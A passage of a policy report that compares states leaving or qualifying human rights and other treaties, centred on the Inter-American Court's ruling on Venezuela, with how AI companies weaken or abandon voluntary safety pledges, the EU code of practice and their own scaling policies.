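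Maduro's government argued that Venezuela had left the Convention properly and that Article 78 preserved its responsibility only for acts before 10 September 2013. It called the 2019 ratification void because Guaidó had no power to represent the state and had not followed the constitutional procedure, which requires the National Assembly's approval and then ratification by the president. The government had never given the confirmation that Article 8 of the Vienna Convention would require for Guaidó's act to take effect. It also cited Venezuela's departure from the organisation in April 2019 as evidence that the state did not want to be bound.

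The government also complained about the procedure. It said it had learned of the case only when the Court notified it in April 2022, because the Commission had sent documents to a Venezuelan mission that no longer existed. The judges rejected the complaint because they found that the documents had gone to the email address the government itself used for official notices.

The government did not attend the hearing on 4 February 2025, and the Court excluded its closing written arguments because they arrived a day late. But the government had objected to one judge, Alberto Borea Odría, who stood aside for this stage. Judge Patricia Pérez Goldberg also withdrew. The remaining five judges ruled unanimously against Venezuela on 21 August 2025, with no separate opinions.

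### How the Court reached its answer

The Commission and the victims' lawyers wanted the Court to accept the ratification at face value. They argued that the General Secretariat had checked and accepted the document, and that it was up to the member states to raise any doubts about Guaidó's authority. The New York City Bar Association likewise said that the Court should look only at the Secretariat's records.

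The Court went further and examined whether the ratification was valid. It started from the decisions of the organisation's political bodies, which had refused to recognise Maduro's new term, affirmed the National Assembly's constitutional authority and accepted the Assembly's representative. The Court held that an interim president appointed by the Assembly could conclude treaties with states that recognised him, including multilateral treaties, especially where the depositary was an organisation that had accredited his representatives. Guaidó was therefore a competent authority under international law when he ratified.

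The Court accepted the backdating on the general principle that a state may voluntarily extend its treaty obligations to earlier events if it does so clearly and unequivocally. Guaidó's document met that standard because it named the exact date. The National Assembly had also approved the backdating beforehand, which the judges took as evidence that the legislature wanted no gap. They also cited the *pro persona* principle, under which a court should prefer the interpretation of a human rights treaty that best protects people.

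The Court's reasoning on backdating is thinly supported. It said that international practice recognises such extensions in various fields, but gave no example. One example is Ukraine's 2014 acceptance of the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over events that had already happened. But that declaration gave a court power over acts that were already crimes, which is easier to justify than making past acts unlawful.

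In the Chacao case the difference may not matter much. Torture was already unlawful under customary law and under the treaty Venezuela had not denounced, so the backdating mainly gave the officers access to a court and a remedy, rather than creating a duty the police could not have known about. Backdating would be harder to defend for a rule that exists only in the Convention or in the Court's reading of it.

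Backdating also places no burden on other states here, because Venezuela owes the obligations to people in Venezuela. A state rejoining an AI treaty, by contrast, could not show inspectors a facility as it was three years earlier. But it could promise to disclose what it had built while outside the treaty, and the other members would have good reason to demand that.

### The argument that the withdrawal was never valid

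The Court could have reached the same result without relying on Guaidó by holding that Chávez's denunciation was invalid from the start. Several of the nine outside briefs made versions of this argument.

One version relied on advisory opinion OC-26/20, in which the Court had listed circumstances that should make other members suspicious of a withdrawal. The Washington College of Law at American University argued that the Court could review the 2012 denunciation under that opinion and the Vienna Convention. In its view, if a state left amid serious abuses and a decline in democracy, and the other members did nothing, the Court would declare the exit void.

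Other briefs relied on Venezuela's constitution. Its Article 23 gives human rights treaties constitutional rank, so on this view the president could not withdraw from the Convention by letter, just as he could not repeal part of the constitution that way. The Venezuelan jurist José Ignacio Hernández argued that the withdrawal was unconstitutional and that the deposit of the new ratification was binding. The human rights centre at the Andrés Bello Catholic University similarly argued that the 2012 withdrawal was invalid and that the 2019 return was valid.

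The victims' own lawyers saw problems with this approach. In *The Jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights over Venezuela*, Briceño, Dávila and colleagues point out that the Court issued OC-26/20 in 2020, so a state could not have known its standards in 2012. The opinion had also left scrutiny of withdrawals to governments, and giving the Court a veto over withdrawals would mean that states could no longer leave freely. The constitutional argument would make an international court the judge of whether a president had broken national law.

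They distinguish between a denunciation's international and domestic effects. It ends the state's international obligations, but it cannot repeal Article 23, so the Convention remained part of Venezuela's constitutional law even while the country was outside the treaty. According to Briceño and colleagues, Venezuelan courts continued to apply it. The distinction is useful and fits the Court's earlier claim that a treaty can keep its domestic effect after a withdrawal. But when national courts are not independent, a constitutional right does little to protect a detainee, and an international court matters most.

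The Court based its jurisdiction on the ratification but also discussed the denunciation. It went through the six suspect circumstances from OC-26/20 and cited its own past findings on political rights, free speech and judicial independence in Venezuela. It said that denouncing a human rights treaty while democratic order is breaking down "compromises the legitimacy" of the act, but it did not say that the denunciation was void. The formal ruling on jurisdiction refers to the paragraphs about the ratification but not to the eleven about the denunciation.

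A future court could cite those paragraphs if a state withdraws in a similar way and does not ratify again. For now, they do not stop a state from leaving with proper notice.

### Is the ruling sound?

Briceño and colleagues, who represented the winning side, go too far when they call the decision "formal and legally unassailable". They warn that reviewing the denunciation would have made the Court a judge of states' treaty acts, but the Court did review one such act when it examined whether Guaidó could ratify.

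Still, there is a good case for the Court's answer. The organisation's members had decided in 2019 who represented Venezuela, three years before the police officers' case reached the Court, so the judges did not pick a government to help these victims. It would also have been odd for a court created under the organisation's treaties to hold that Venezuela's accredited representative could vote in the organisation's General Assembly but that the government he represented could not sign its documents.

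Savino criticizes the judgment for mixing the application of a human rights treaty with the recognition of governments, which is normally a matter for states and political bodies. Courts may end up conferring legitimacy indirectly, and rival governments might make treaty commitments to strengthen their political claims. Savino also thinks the Court avoided deciding who represented Venezuela. That is hard to reconcile with the judgment, which describes Guaidó as the head of an accredited government and a competent authority. If anything, this description strengthens Savino's criticism about recognizing governments.

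The Court's formula also does not explain why Guaidó's ratification would count for every party to the Convention. The Court said he could make treaties with the states that recognised him, but five parties (Bolivia, El Salvador, Mexico, Nicaragua and Uruguay) were among the seven members that had voted against accepting his representative in April 2019. Presumably his ratification counts for them because none of them objected when he deposited it, and because, under the Court's old reasoning in OC-2/82, a state joins the Convention by taking on obligations to individuals rather than by striking bargains with each other member.

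The judgment doesn't settle whether a recognised government without control of the territory could also take its country out of the Convention. It should be able to under the Court's account of who can act for a state, but not under the *pro persona* principle. A rule about representation that works only for joining would look like a preference for a particular result.

Guaidó's lack of control matters most for compliance. He could promise that Venezuela would obey the Court, but he commanded none of the officials who would have to do so. This is not decisive in law, because a treaty binds the state rather than the cabinet that signed it, and later governments often inherit obligations they dislike. But this case is unusual because the government in actual control opposed the promise when Guaidó made it. Helfer explained the Caribbean withdrawals by arguing that states faced stricter obligations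 than they had accepted. Maduro's government could say, with more justification, that it had not accepted Guaidó's commitments at all.

The result also depends on the treaty's depositary, the organization that keeps its paperwork. Maduro's diplomats kept Venezuela's seat at the United Nations throughout, so the same ratification would probably have failed if the UN had been the depositary. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this dependence by naming the body that decides who acts for a member with rival governments.

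The ruling seems defensible on who could represent Venezuela and weaker on backdating the ratification, but it seems better than declaring the 2012 withdrawal void. It leaves Article 78 intact. Because it depends on a very unusual sequence of events, it offers little to people in other countries that withdraw.

### What has changed since the ruling

As far as is publicly known, the Court has not decided whether Venezuela violated the Chacao officers' rights. The August 2025 judgment only dismissed the state's objections and sent the case on to the merits. The Court had said in an earlier order that a second hearing might follow (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2024).

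Other cases from the reopened years have moved ahead. One concerns Óscar Pérez and six others, whom security forces killed at El Junquito, outside Caracas, in January 2018. *Corte IDH recibió los alegatos orales finales* (Jorquera, 2026) reports that the Court heard closing arguments on 17 June 2026 on whether the killings were extrajudicial executions. The Court had not yet ruled at that point.

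Another case concerns Fernando Albán, an opposition councillor who died in the custody of the intelligence service in 2018, according to Runrun.es' *CIDH* (2026). In August 2026 the Commission concluded that the state had executed him and covered it up. It asked the Court to order an investigation that would punish those responsible up the chain of command, Infobae's *CIDH solicita condenar a Venezuela en un caso* (2026) reported. Without the 2019 ratification, both cases would have had to rely on treaties that Venezuela never denounced, or stop at the Commission's recommendations.

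Some of the most prominent recent proceedings do not depend on the ruling, because they concern events that took place when Venezuela was undoubtedly a member. Infobae's *La Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos ordenó el cierre de El Helicoide* (2026) covers a judgment ordering Venezuela to close a notorious Caracas detention centre within 18 months. The victim, a student named Jorge Rojas, was arrested at a protest in September 2003. In October 2026, the Court held its first public hearing on the deaths of 19 people around an opposition march on 11 April 2002, according to MercoPress' *La Corte Interamericana juzga las muertes del 11 de abril de 2002* (2026).

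Compliance looks poor so far. On 30 January 2026, the interim president, Delcy Rodríguez, announced that El Helicoide would close and become a social and sports centre. In June, CiberCuba's *Inter-American Court orders the closure of El Helicoide* (2026) listed this among the government's unfulfilled promises. Confirmado's *Opacidad oficial* (2026) reports that the state received the judgment on 10 June and had not responded publicly by early September. The government still has until December 2027 to close El Helicoide.

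Venezuela's record in older cases is a reason for pessimism. The Court issued its 2011 judgment in *Chocrón Chocrón* while Venezuela was undisputedly a full member. In *Caso Chocrón Chocrón Vs. Venezuela* (2024), a later order in the same case, the Court noted that it had found in 2015, 2016 and 2023 that the state had breached its duty to report on compliance. Disagreement over the 2019 ratification cannot explain this failure to report, because it does not affect the 2011 judgment.

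Venezuela's politics have changed more than its attitude to the Court. Maduro lost power on 3 January 2026, and a provisional administration under Rodríguez took over (LabPaz, 2026). As foreign minister in 2017, Rodríguez had threatened to take the country out of the Organization of American States. In July 2026 her government formalised Venezuela's exit from the International Criminal Court. *Venezuela formalizó su salida de la Corte Penal Internacional* (Gonzalez Tomadin, 2026) links that exit to a long dispute over the court's investigations of senior officials.

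The OAS considers that Venezuela never left. Its Secretary General, Albert Ramdin, said on 10 September 2026 that the country was still a member and did not need to rejoin, and urged it to appoint a representative to its empty seat. According to Diario Primicia's *OEA insta a Venezuela a nombrar un representante para retomar su participación* (2026), Ramdin saw no sign that Caracas planned to do so, though he suggested that private talks were under way.

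Rodríguez could now settle much of the legal doubt, since her government controls the territory and Ramdin is asking it for a representative. If it confirmed Guaidó's ratification, the objection under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention would disappear. It could also denounce the American Convention again, because the five-year wait in Article 78 has expired even if it restarted in 2019. But the American Convention would bind Venezuela for another year, and by giving notice the government would concede that Venezuela had been a party all along, or at least since 2019.

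## How often do states leave or qualify treaties, and with what effect?

States rarely leave treaties. Between 1945 and 2004 they left a multilateral treaty about once for every twenty times they joined one. States that leave an international organisation return about half the time. Reservations are common in human rights treaties and rare in economic ones. States that leave seem to lose some trust, and one state's exit does not usually lead others to leave, though a powerful state's exit can. None of this shows how well treaties work, because states mostly join treaties they expect to keep, and they can break a treaty without leaving it.

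### Two exits among 25 members

Two of the 25 states (8%) that have joined the American Convention have denounced it. The record looks much more stable when measured by time, since the 25 states have together been members for more than a thousand years, or about 500 years per exit.

Two exits among 25 members, and one return after those two exits, are too few cases to give reliable rates. If every member had the same chance of leaving, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from 1% to 26%. The one return is compatible with almost any rate of return. The calculation also assumes that states decide independently and for similar reasons, but the two exits had little in common.

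Even the number of exits is open to dispute. The main list in the Organization of American States table marks only Trinidad and Tobago as having denounced the Convention. It gives Venezuela's 2019 ratification but omits the one from 1977, so a researcher using it would count one exit. That count is also legally correct if the Court was right that the Convention has bound Venezuela continuously.

### Exits across all treaties

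The registers of the United Nations and other treaty offices, a much larger sample, record 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. The number of exits rose over the period, but so did the number of states and treaties. As a share of all ratifications made up to each date, exits held steady or fell slightly.

From 1975 onwards, a state left a multilateral treaty about every ten days. But only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 (3.5%) lost a member.

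The total of 1,547 is only a rough measure of serious ruptures. It includes housekeeping, such as a foreign ministry clearing out obsolete agreements, or a state joining a revised labour convention that automatically cancels the old one. It also leaves out notices that states revoked in time, and exits from treaties with no exit clause, such as North Korea's attempt to leave the UN Covenant in 1997. States had left 14% of the treaties concluded in 1945–1949 and very few of the recent ones, either because old treaties become outdated or because states have had longer to leave them.

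Whether a treaty has an exit clause depends heavily on its subject. Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) found exit clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 agreements registered with the UN. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. An earlier survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 put the overall share near 90%, so the figure depends on the sample. On this evidence, the American Convention is typical of human rights treaties, and the UN Covenant is the exception.

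The most common exit clause requires advance notice, usually six or twelve months. Some treaties also bar withdrawal for the first few years. Very few require a state to give reasons.

An exit clause makes joining a treaty less risky, so more states may join and they may promise more. But it also gives each member less reason to spend money on compliance, since its partners could leave next year. Negotiators therefore want leaving to be easy enough to attract members but hard enough that nobody does it casually, and there is no formula for deciding how hard to make it.

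### Why states leave, what it costs and how many return

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. The count comes from news archives, checked against the organisations' own records. It covers formal organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Many treaties create no such body, so the results apply to human rights treaties only by analogy.

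They interpret most withdrawals as a last attempt to bargain. A state tries to change an organisation from inside, fails, and then threatens to leave or leaves. States are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have diverged from those of other members, or when their power is declining and they expect to have less leverage later. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended.

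Trinidad and Tobago partly fits this account, since it asked for faster procedures before it left the American Convention, but it did not rejoin when the Commission sped up. Venezuela under Chávez wasn't visibly bargaining for anything.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also tested two popular explanations for withdrawal. They found little evidence that populist and nationalist governments systematically leave more often, or that states leave organisations with strong enforcement powers more often than weak ones. The second result seems to conflict with Helfer's argument that Caribbean states left because their obligations had become stricter. Both can be right if states leave when obligations suddenly tighten. Comparing strict and lenient organisations would not detect that, because states that join a strict organisation know what they are accepting.

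States threaten to leave far more often than they actually leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite one estimate that states do not carry out about 90% of their threats. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) found a smaller gap for regional organisations, with more than 120 threats and over 50 exits since 1945. These totals do not show how often states carry out their threats, because a state can leave without a recorded threat. But they suggest that regional organisations should take threats more seriously than the 90% figure implies.

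About half of the states that withdraw from an organisation later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, in the 1980s, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Repeat cases like this one count several times in the data, but states that left recently have had little time to return, so the eventual share may be higher than half.

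States have even returned after exits that the treaty did not allow. In the 1950s the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization, and Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia left UNESCO. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. None of these organisations had an exit clause at the time. All of the states returned within a few years and accepted the official description of their absence as a pause in participation. Many paid part of their membership fees for the missed years.

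The Inter-American Court's ruling that Venezuela never stopped being bound also removes the gap from the legal record. But in the earlier cases, the governments controlled their countries and wanted to return.

A state that leaves a treaty can also rejoin it on new terms. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the ban on commercial whaling. Trinidad and Tobago had already tried this with the UN complaints protocol.

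Leaving an international organization appears to harm a country's standing. *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) reports that after a country leaves, political risk firms are more likely to downgrade it, other countries are less likely to sign later treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* argues that a state that leaves a treaty damages its relations with the other members rather than its reputation in general. Using data on all treaties registered with the UN, the paper finds that those members go on to ratify fewer agreements with the state that left. On this view, a state that had no stake in the treaty has little reason to react.

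Both findings may overstate the penalty for leaving. A state that leaves has often been increasingly at odds with the other members for years, and that disagreement might have led to fewer agreements with them even if it had stayed.

### Reservations as evasion or as a sign of seriousness

Reservations are far more common in human rights agreements than in other fields. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of a 2016 book by Koremenos, draws on a random sample of UN-registered agreements in four fields. By the time the agreements entered into force, states had attached reservations to 32% of the human rights agreements but only 1% of the economic ones.

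Reciprocity probably explains much of the difference, because it deters reservations to economic treaties much more than to human rights treaties. Economic agreements also offer flexibility through end dates. More than 80% of those in the sample had one, so a dissatisfied state could wait for the agreement to expire.

Researchers disagree about why states make reservations. Some think states use them to look committed while avoiding the duties that matter. Others think they come from governments that have read the treaty closely, compared it with their own law and intend to comply with what they sign.

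Neumayer (2005), in *Qualified Ratification*, tested these readings by counting each country's reservations, declarations and similar statements on six core human rights treaties. He found that liberal democracies make more of them than other countries. If such statements were mainly a form of evasion, liberal democracies should make fewer, so he concluded that the evidence favours the second reading.

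*Avoiding Obligation*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, defends the first. It argues that governments use reservations to avoid legal obligations that would have real consequences. On this account, the consequences depend on how far a country's own law already constrains the government and how likely its courts are to enforce the treaty.

Both accounts predict more reservations from countries with strong courts, many of which are democracies, so Neumayer's result does not favor either one. A government with independent courts has good reason to exclude a clause that conflicts with its law, because a judge may otherwise enforce it, while a government that controls its courts can accept every clause and ignore them all.

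Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020), in *Reserving Rights*, compared individual clauses instead of countries, coding reservations to each paragraph of ten core human rights treaties. States were more likely to make reservations to paragraphs that create strong, precise duties and require domestic action. The type of government or legal system did not by itself explain the pattern. States seem to go through a treaty clause by clause and exclude the most demanding parts.

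This suggests that the content of a reservation is more informative than the number of reservations, though it does not settle the motive either, since a careful government and an evasive one would both focus on the most demanding clauses. A statistical study could count Barbados and El Salvador as one reserving state each, although El Salvador's open-ended reservation leaves much more room for evasion than Barbados's specific ones. Judged by the number of reservations, a dictatorship that joined without any and then ignored the treaty would look as committed as any other member.

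Outside pressure may help to remove reservations. By 2014, states had lodged 597 objections to other states' reservations across nine UN human rights treaties, with the Netherlands, Sweden, Germany, Finland and Norway objecting most often. Researchers who modelled the withdrawal of reservations found that each objection after the first was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the chance that a state would drop its reservation. A review of the state by the treaty's expert committee was associated with a rise of about 12 points in the same year.

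The review figure needs some caution because the researchers seem to have recorded a review only if it took place in the year a state withdrew a reservation, which would itself create part of the link between reviews and withdrawals. The result for objections is more useful because it suggests that an objection may have some political effect, even though its legal effect is slight. Barbados's reservations to the American Convention, which are still in place, drew no objections.

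### Do exits spread?

One exit does not usually lead to others, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. When withdrawals do cluster, it is often because a single country leaves several organisations. Canada, for example, left three in the early 2010s after passing an austerity budget.

The main exception is the departure of a powerful state. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark. But several of them may have left because they shared Britain's complaint about value for money, rather than because Britain had left.

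The withdrawals from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines look more like a response to a shared threat. No member had left before 2025, when Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. All five border Russia, counting its exclave of Kaliningrad, and all cited the danger from Russia after its invasion of Ukraine.

The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025, which probably made it easier for each government to defend the decision. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay, so a shared border did not make withdrawal inevitable.

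Under the mine ban treaty's exit clause, a state that is at war when its six months' notice ends stays bound until the war is over. The clause was meant to keep the ban in force when a government would most want to use mines. Ukraine, which could not leave while at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension. Its response shows how hard it is to keep the ban in force during a war.

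The recent withdrawals from the International Criminal Court came close together, but apart from a joint announcement by three Sahel states, there is little sign that one caused another. Hungary announced its exit in April 2025 while hosting Israel's prime minister, whom the court had ordered its members to arrest, and gave formal notice in June. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving together, and accused the court of selective justice. Their military governments had already formed an alliance and left the West African regional bloc. Venezuela's exit in 2026 followed an investigation of its own officials.

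An earlier episode at the court supports this. Burundi, South Africa and Gambia all gave notice of withdrawal within a few weeks in late 2016, and many observers expected a mass African exit. Only Burundi left. Gambia revoked its notice after a change of government, and South Africa revoked its notice after a national court ruled that the executive needed parliament's approval.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, twice. The treaty barred members from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but it could not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. President Biden rejoined as soon as he took office, so the country was outside the treaty for only 107 days.

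The second exit was much faster because the three-year bar had long expired. Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the United States was out a year later. Such a bar protects a new treaty while members are still deciding whether to rely on it, but it does not protect an older one.

No other state had followed the United States, the world's largest economy, out of the Paris Agreement by the time either American exit took effect. This may be partly because each member sets its own emissions target, so a government that dislikes the treaty can stay in and promise less. A member of the UN Industrial Development Organization, by contrast, had to leave to stop paying its dues.

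The United States may find it harder to rejoin the Paris Agreement next time. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced plans to leave 66 international bodies and treaties, including the 1992 UN climate convention. Only parties to that convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first.

These withdrawals are smaller in scale than the number 66 suggests. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of them are on the list. Most of the other entries are forums, funds and programmes, some of which have no member states. Still, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas name four formal organisations on the list, which is about the worldwide total of withdrawals in a normal year. Their finding that withdrawals are not becoming more frequent rests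 on data that end in 2022, so it cannot show whether 2025 and 2026 broke the pattern.

### Why low exit rates do not prove that commitments hold

Records of compliance and withdrawal are hard to interpret because of the selection problem: states that expect to comply with a treaty join it more readily, so they might have had the same good record without it. Suppose that 100 states consider a treaty banning a practice that only 20 of them use. The other 80 join because they have nothing to change, and the 20 stay out. The treaty then has perfect compliance and no withdrawals, but it has not changed any state's behaviour.

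Now suppose that all 100 states join and the 20 quietly continue doing what the treaty prohibits. Again nobody leaves, because a state that can break a rule without consequences has no need to leave. Caribbean governments, for example, often ignored recommendations on death row prisoners while staying in the complaints systems.

For this reason, an exit is sometimes evidence that a treaty constrained its members. Finland and its neighbours gave notice, explained their reasons and waited six months to leave the mine ban, when they could have stayed in and stockpiled mines in secret. This suggests that they took the obligation seriously while it lasted. A treaty that a few states leave in this way may constrain states more than one that no state bothers to leave.

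Researchers judge whether a treaty works by estimating what its members would have done without it, and they have reached different conclusions. Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* combined statistics with case studies and found that ratification improves rights practices on average, most of all in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Neumayer's *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?* found that ratification rarely has an effect in all countries, and that improvement is typically more likely in more democratic ones. A review of research across many fields was more pessimistic, as the title of Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* indicates.

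Simmons and Neumayer disagree about the average effect of human rights treaties, but both found that the effect depends on conditions inside the country. Simmons attributes improvements mostly to people with a stake in the rights, rather than to pressure from other states or the UN. These people can do more with a treaty where they are free to organise and sue. In a stable autocracy they may have no way to use it, so the government can remain a member indefinitely with almost no consequences.

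Membership records would be just as ambiguous for an AI treaty. If no state had left after ten years, the members might have given up something they wanted to build, never wanted to build it, or built it where inspectors could not look. Only evidence of what the members did, such as inspection results, could distinguish these cases.

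## How do AI companies qualify or abandon safety commitments?

AI companies usually qualify a safety commitment through its wording and abandon it by publishing a new version. None of the three main joint pledges since 2023 sets a notice period for leaving. In the newest, the White House accord of September 2026, the six signatories' only firm promise is to keep meeting. Companies' own safety policies are more detailed, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each included a clause that lets them do less if their rivals do less.

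Laws in the EU and California limit how freely companies can qualify or abandon safety commitments. The EU's AI Act binds even companies that refuse to sign its accompanying voluntary code. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to justify any material change within 30 days of making it.

### What the joint pledges require

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House under President Biden. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies "commit to" red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but they only "work toward" sharing information about risks. Commitments about particular models cover only models more powerful than the best available in mid-2023. The companies said they intended the commitments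 to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and wrote nothing about withdrawing earlier.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds.

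That is the strongest promise in any of the joint pledges, but each company chooses its own thresholds. The signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish the change and their reasons. A company could therefore raise a threshold it was about to cross and still claim to have kept the pledge.

President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here is simply Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should have:

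- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

In the accord, the companies recommend these demanding measures but don't promise to take them. They wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, and used "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could prove a breach of them. Its author, Connor Martin, used to negotiate binding security agreements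 with companies for the US Treasury.

Anthropic has since read the text more generously, describing it in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) as an accord in which companies "pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". That reading is useful because others can now hold Anthropic to it, but it doesn't bind the other five companies.

| Pledge | Signatories | Strongest promise | Reporting | Notice or exit term |
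|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | To red-team models | Public reports on significant new models | None; meant to last until similar regulation |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks | A public framework, and reasons for changing it | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 companies | To meet regularly on standards | To a committee of each company's own board | None reported |

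Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start". By contrast, it reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks, who did not sign, treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord allows for later laws but does not promise any.

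In August 2026, the White House met the leading AI companies to clear up confusion over how it would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the resulting rules. The public can read the accord, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments under the unpublished rules.

### How well companies kept the earlier pledges

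*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed scores for the 2023 commitments, using a rubric to grade what the 16 signatories had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

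Those figures measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that said nothing about it would also score zero. Companies have good reasons to keep security details secret, particularly for model weights. But the 2023 commitments gave nobody the right to inspect a company, and outsiders had only public evidence.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required a document by a certain date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies at the end of 2025, almost a year after the deadline. That is 60% of the 20 signatories. xAI published a draft on time and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six.

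Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve company safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. The criteria were stricter than the companies' Seoul commitments, so a low score is evidence that a framework is weak, but not necessarily that the company broke its commitments.

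Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the safety documentation weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments through this delay, and Google maintained that it was meeting them. Google never withdrew from the pledge or announced an exception, and no one had authority under the pledge to settle the dispute.

Compliance with the 2026 accord would be even harder to score, because a company that never hired an outside auditor would not have contradicted a statement that companies should have one.

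### Signing one chapter of the EU code

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is the closest parallel among companies to partial ratification of a treaty. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright chapter an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

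A company that rejects a chapter still has the legal duties behind it. All it gives up is a recognised way of proving that it meets them. Under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether it has signed or not, must:

- keep technical documentation and give the necessary information to businesses that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
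- publish a summary of the content it used for training;
- for the most powerful models, also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The EU AI Act exempts some open-source models from its documentation duties, but the exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

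A company that has not signed the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission suggested that such companies compare their measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and warned that they might receive more requests for information than signatories. By refusing to sign, Meta kept its freedom to choose its methods, but the Commission is still likely to judge them against the code.

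The duties applied from August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could impose fines for breaking them only from 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and, in serious cases, order a company to withdraw it from the market. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

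This arrangement makes refusal much less damaging than it would be in a purely voluntary scheme. If Anthropic withdrew from the White House accord, it would immediately have no obligations under it. If it withdrew from the EU code, it would, like Meta, have the same duties but find it harder to prove that it meets them. By signing only one chapter, xAI also publicly showed regulators which parts it objects to.

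### How companies rewrote their own policies

The Seoul commitments left the details to each company's own policy, and three of those policies have gone through several versions. Companies have expanded their policies to cover new risks and added reports and outside reviews, but they have also made their promises to stop more conditional.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, grouped models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic committed to pause training if it could not meet the safeguards for the next level in time. The one exception was an extreme emergency in which a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic said it could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" after consulting governments.

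Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, had a much wider exception that no longer required a rogue state. Anthropic wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

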